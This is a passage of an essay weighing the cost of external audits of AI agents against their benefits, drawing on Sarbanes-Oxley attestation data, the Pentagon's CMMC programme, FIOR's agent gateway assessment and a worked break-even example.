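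GAO warns that its sample doesn't represent all public companies. The exact price of an attestation is also unknown because the auditor examines the controls and the accounts together and usually sends one bill. The fee increase doesn't include the extra time employees spend finding documents and answering questions. One exempt biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would raise its audit fees from $500,000 to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs.

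Self-assessment is expensive here too. In a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti, companies with a single location spent an average of about $700,000 a year on internal compliance with the act, and those with ten or more spent about $1.6 million. GAO sampled different companies, but the figures suggest that the auditor often adds less to the total cost than the company's own work does.

The cost of attestation can also change with the rules. A study that GAO summarises found that fees rose by more than 50% when companies became subject to attestation between 2004 and 2007, compared with about 8% at companies already subject to it. Regulators dropped some of the required procedures in 2007. Early prices for auditing AI agents may likewise be a poor guide to later ones, although prices will not necessarily fall. The head of the drug developer Arcutis said attestation had cost his company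 $11 million to date, and that its auditor's fees had risen by 24% in the last year (Thomson Reuters' *House panel revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as smaller companies cite rising burdens*).

The benefits of this spending are harder to determine. One measure is how often companies restate their accounts because of a serious error. From 2014 to 2016, the average annual rate of such restatements was 2.5% for small exempt companies and 2.7% for mid-sized companies that needed attestation. Exempt "emerging growth companies", which are mostly young, had a rate of 4.0%. Over a longer period, exempt companies look worse. They accounted for 62% of all restatements in 2023, though they were only about half of the companies filing accounts.

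None of these figures isolates the effect of attestation. Exempt companies are smaller and often younger, and such companies are more likely to have weak controls anyway. Restatements also include only errors that somebody found. A more thorough auditor could therefore increase restatements at first, while an exempt company with few restatements might have errors that nobody has noticed.

Auditors also miss many faults. A 2023 study summarised by GAO found that only 34% of companies that later restated their accounts had received a warning from the auditor about their controls during the period of the error or the year before. The other 66% had received a favourable opinion. The 34% is not the share of all faults that auditors catch, because companies that repaired their controls after a warning may never have needed to restate their accounts. Still, the finding is a good reason not to assume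 that an external audit of an AI agent would catch nearly everything.

Exemption may also cost a company money. In several studies GAO reviewed, emerging growth companies sold their shares at a larger discount when they went public, probably because investors had less information. The law that exempted them from auditor attestation also relaxed other disclosure rules, so it's unclear from these studies how much of the discount comes from the missing attestation. An AI agent vendor that skips an audit might similarly have to charge customers less or accept more liability.

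### The assessment of FIOR's agent gateway

In a recent British case, an outside assessment of FIOR's AI agent gateway took under six months, according to the company's chief executive. FIOR was founded in 2025, and its gateway sits between AI agents and a company's other systems, checks each agent's identity and permissions, and blocks unauthorised actions. The security firm NCC Group assessed 72 claims about the gateway using a method from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment*, which reported the timing, doesn't give a price.

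The report, dated 9 November 2026, recorded no unmet claims and one doubt, about whether people with disabilities could use the product securely. Assessors mainly reviewed evidence that FIOR supplied. They examined whether the gateway can protect itself, which doesn't establish that it stops every harmful action by an agent. The report still gives customers a reason to ask FIOR what information leaves their organisation. FIOR says none does, but the assessors documented connections from the gateway to a system that FIOR hosts. Biometric Update notes that the report doesn't specify what data these connections carry.

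The findings apply only to version 26.2, which FIOR released three days after the date of the report. Later versions need reassessment. If FIOR released a new version every month and each reassessment took six months, the assessors would always be about six versions behind. Reassessment would probably be faster than the first assessment because the assessors would already know the product, but they would have to finish within a month to keep up.

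### When an external audit pays for itself

Suppose a company has already tested its purchasing agent and is deciding whether to add an external audit. The audit pays for itself when

*C* < *d* × *p* × *L*

where *C* is the extra cost of the audit, *d* is the extra chance of catching a serious fault, *p* is the chance that the agent has such a fault, and *L* is the loss that catching it would prevent.

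The figures in this example are invented. The audit costs $60,000, including staff time. The company's own tests would catch a serious fault 50% of the time, and adding the audit would raise this to 80%, so *d* is 0.3. There is a 10% chance that the agent has a serious fault, which would cost customers $3 million in false payments over a year. The expected saving is 0.3 × 0.1 × $3 million = $90,000, so the audit is worth buying.

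Whether the audit saves money depends heavily on *d*, the number companies know least about. If the auditor mostly finds faults that the company's own team would have found, and *d* is only 0.15, the saving falls to $45,000, which is less than the audit costs. None of the cases in which insiders and outsiders examined the same AI system produced an estimate of *d*. A company could start to estimate it by recording which faults only its auditor found.

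Delay can also change the cost comparison. If the company holds back a version that would earn $20,000 a week, a four-week wait adds $80,000 to the cost of the audit, more than the audit fee itself.

The audit may also be worth its price to all parties combined but not to the vendor alone. If the contract limits the vendor's liability to $500,000, the vendor's own expected saving is only $15,000, so it has little reason to spend $60,000 on an audit unless customers insist. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser similarly calls demand from buyers the clearest reason for a vendor to seek the certificate. He also advises buyers to check for ISO/IEC 42001 certification, so a vendor may have to pay for two assessments.

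### How model changes alter the result

The example assumed that the agent stayed the same all year. Suppose instead that the company replaces the underlying model every month, each new model has its own 10% chance of a serious fault, and a fault costs $250,000 for each month it goes unnoticed. An audit of one version protects customers for only a month, so its expected saving is 0.3 × 0.1 × $250,000 = $7,500, an eighth of its cost. Auditing all 12 versions would cost $720,000 and save an expected $90,000.

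Automatic retests could make the audit worth its cost, but only if they catch enough faults. Suppose the auditor does one full audit and then retests each of the other 11 versions for $2,000, for a total of $82,000. If the retests are as good as the full audit at catching faults that the company missed, the saving returns to $90,000, slightly more than the cost. If they catch only half as many, the saving is $48,750, which is less than the cost.

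Some faults don't depend on the model. If the purchasing agent wrongly has permission to change a supplier's bank details, replacing the model won't remove the fault, but once the company corrects the permission, it can stay corrected. An audit that finds such faults stays useful all year. In the example, a single yearly audit is worth its cost if at least 64% of the expected loss comes from these lasting faults and the rest from faults that change when the model changes.

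For an agent that changes often, it therefore makes sense to have outside auditors check mainly permissions, logs and release procedures, and an internal team test behaviour after every change. The auditors could check a sample of those tests, which costs far less than repeating them all.

### The burden on small firms

Audits burden small companies more because much of the cost is fixed. The Department of Defense estimates that a small firm pays about 91% as much for certification as a larger one, though it has far less revenue. Two studies in GAO's review found that the cost of complying with Section 404 also takes up a larger share of a small company's assets.

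Audit requirements can reduce competition. Suppliers told Reuters that compliance costs in the hundreds of thousands of dollars and long waits for audits were making them reconsider defence work (Reuters' *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*). A company seeking its first contract may have to pay for the assessment before it earns anything from the work, whereas an established competitor can spread the cost over existing contracts. Start-ups that sell AI agents would face the same problem if every large customer demanded a certificate.

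Removing a legal requirement may not reduce costs much if customers still impose it. In a survey by Redspin, which sells CMMC assessments, only 23.3% of main contractors said they were relaxing certification requirements for their subcontractors after the Pentagon's suspension, and 39.5% had not decided (MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*). Redspin gains from continued demand, but large customers have their own reasons to keep requiring certification.

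Financial help and shared systems could reduce the burden without dropping the check. CSIS suggests ten-year government loans and notes that Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already offer grants that can cover CMMC costs. Witnesses at the November hearing proposed secure online workspaces, so that suppliers could handle sensitive files without each building a protected system. For AI agents, the equivalent would be a shared platform that controls permissions and keeps logs. An assessor could examine the platform once, then assess only what each small vendor had added.

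### Whether there are enough assessors

A shortage of assessors raises prices and lengthens delays, but the evidence from the Pentagon's CMMC programme is mixed. By late 2025 the programme had 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors, and GAO warned that the Pentagon had not shown these could meet demand. ExecutiveGov adds that the Pentagon had no documented plan for managing the risks of relying on private assessors.

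The SBA's comparison of about 100 approved assessors with more than 120,000 small businesses overstates the shortage, because many of those businesses could have assessed themselves. The Department of Defense based its calculations on about 2,600 certifications in the programme's second year, 1,926 of them at small firms.

Some assessors say they have spare capacity. ISI Defense's *CMMC Bottleneck* reports that assessors completed 125 certifications in February, when they had capacity for 1,496. It attributes the gap to contractors who are not ready, and says that assessors spend much of their time on advice and practice assessments. ISI Defense offers contractors advice on certification, so it has a commercial interest in this explanation. Redspin also disputes that waits are long, and told ExecutiveGov that earlier appointments often become available. If these firms are right, helping companies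 prepare would shorten the process more than training more assessors would.

The shortage of assessors could be worse for AI agents, because assessing an agent means designing new attacks and judging unfamiliar behaviour, whereas a CMMC assessor needs to understand 110 stable requirements. When assessors are scarce, companies also have to decide which agents need them most.

### Matching the check to the risk

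CMMC and Sarbanes-Oxley use different criteria to decide which companies need outside checks. CMMC requirements depend mainly on the information a contractor handles. Companies with only basic contract information assess themselves every year against 15 requirements. Those with more sensitive information must meet the 110 requirements of Level 2, and the government also assesses a few on the most sensitive programmes, free of charge. The Department of Defense refused to exempt small firms because a stolen file does the same damage whatever the size of the firm that lost it. Sarbanes-Oxley exempts companies largely by size, which is reasonable when the main danger is to investors and they have less money at stake in smaller companies.

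AI agents are closer to the defence case. A start-up with ten employees can sell an agent that approves millions of dollars in payments, while a large company may sell one that only sorts email. The level of checking should therefore depend on what the agent can do. In the break-even example, if the purchasing agent could cause at most $100,000 in losses before someone noticed, the expected saving from the audit would fall to $3,000. Self-assessment would be enough, and a strict payment limit would help the customer more than a $60,000 audit.

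Such a system needs clear boundaries between the levels, and CMMC shows the problems that unclear ones cause. Government agencies often mark information inconsistently, so contractors protect whole packages of data when only a small part is sensitive, and main contractors demand Level 2 from suppliers that may never need it. The Pentagon's reform task force outlined short- and medium-term changes in October (Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026)). According to a witness at the November hearing, the task force concluded that clearer marking could reduce the number of companies facing these costs more than any other change.

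A boundary based on an AI agent's permissions would be easier to apply than one based on a general label such as "high-risk", because an assessor can check permissions in the agent's settings. A vendor that later widened those permissions would then know that the agent needed a stricter check before release.
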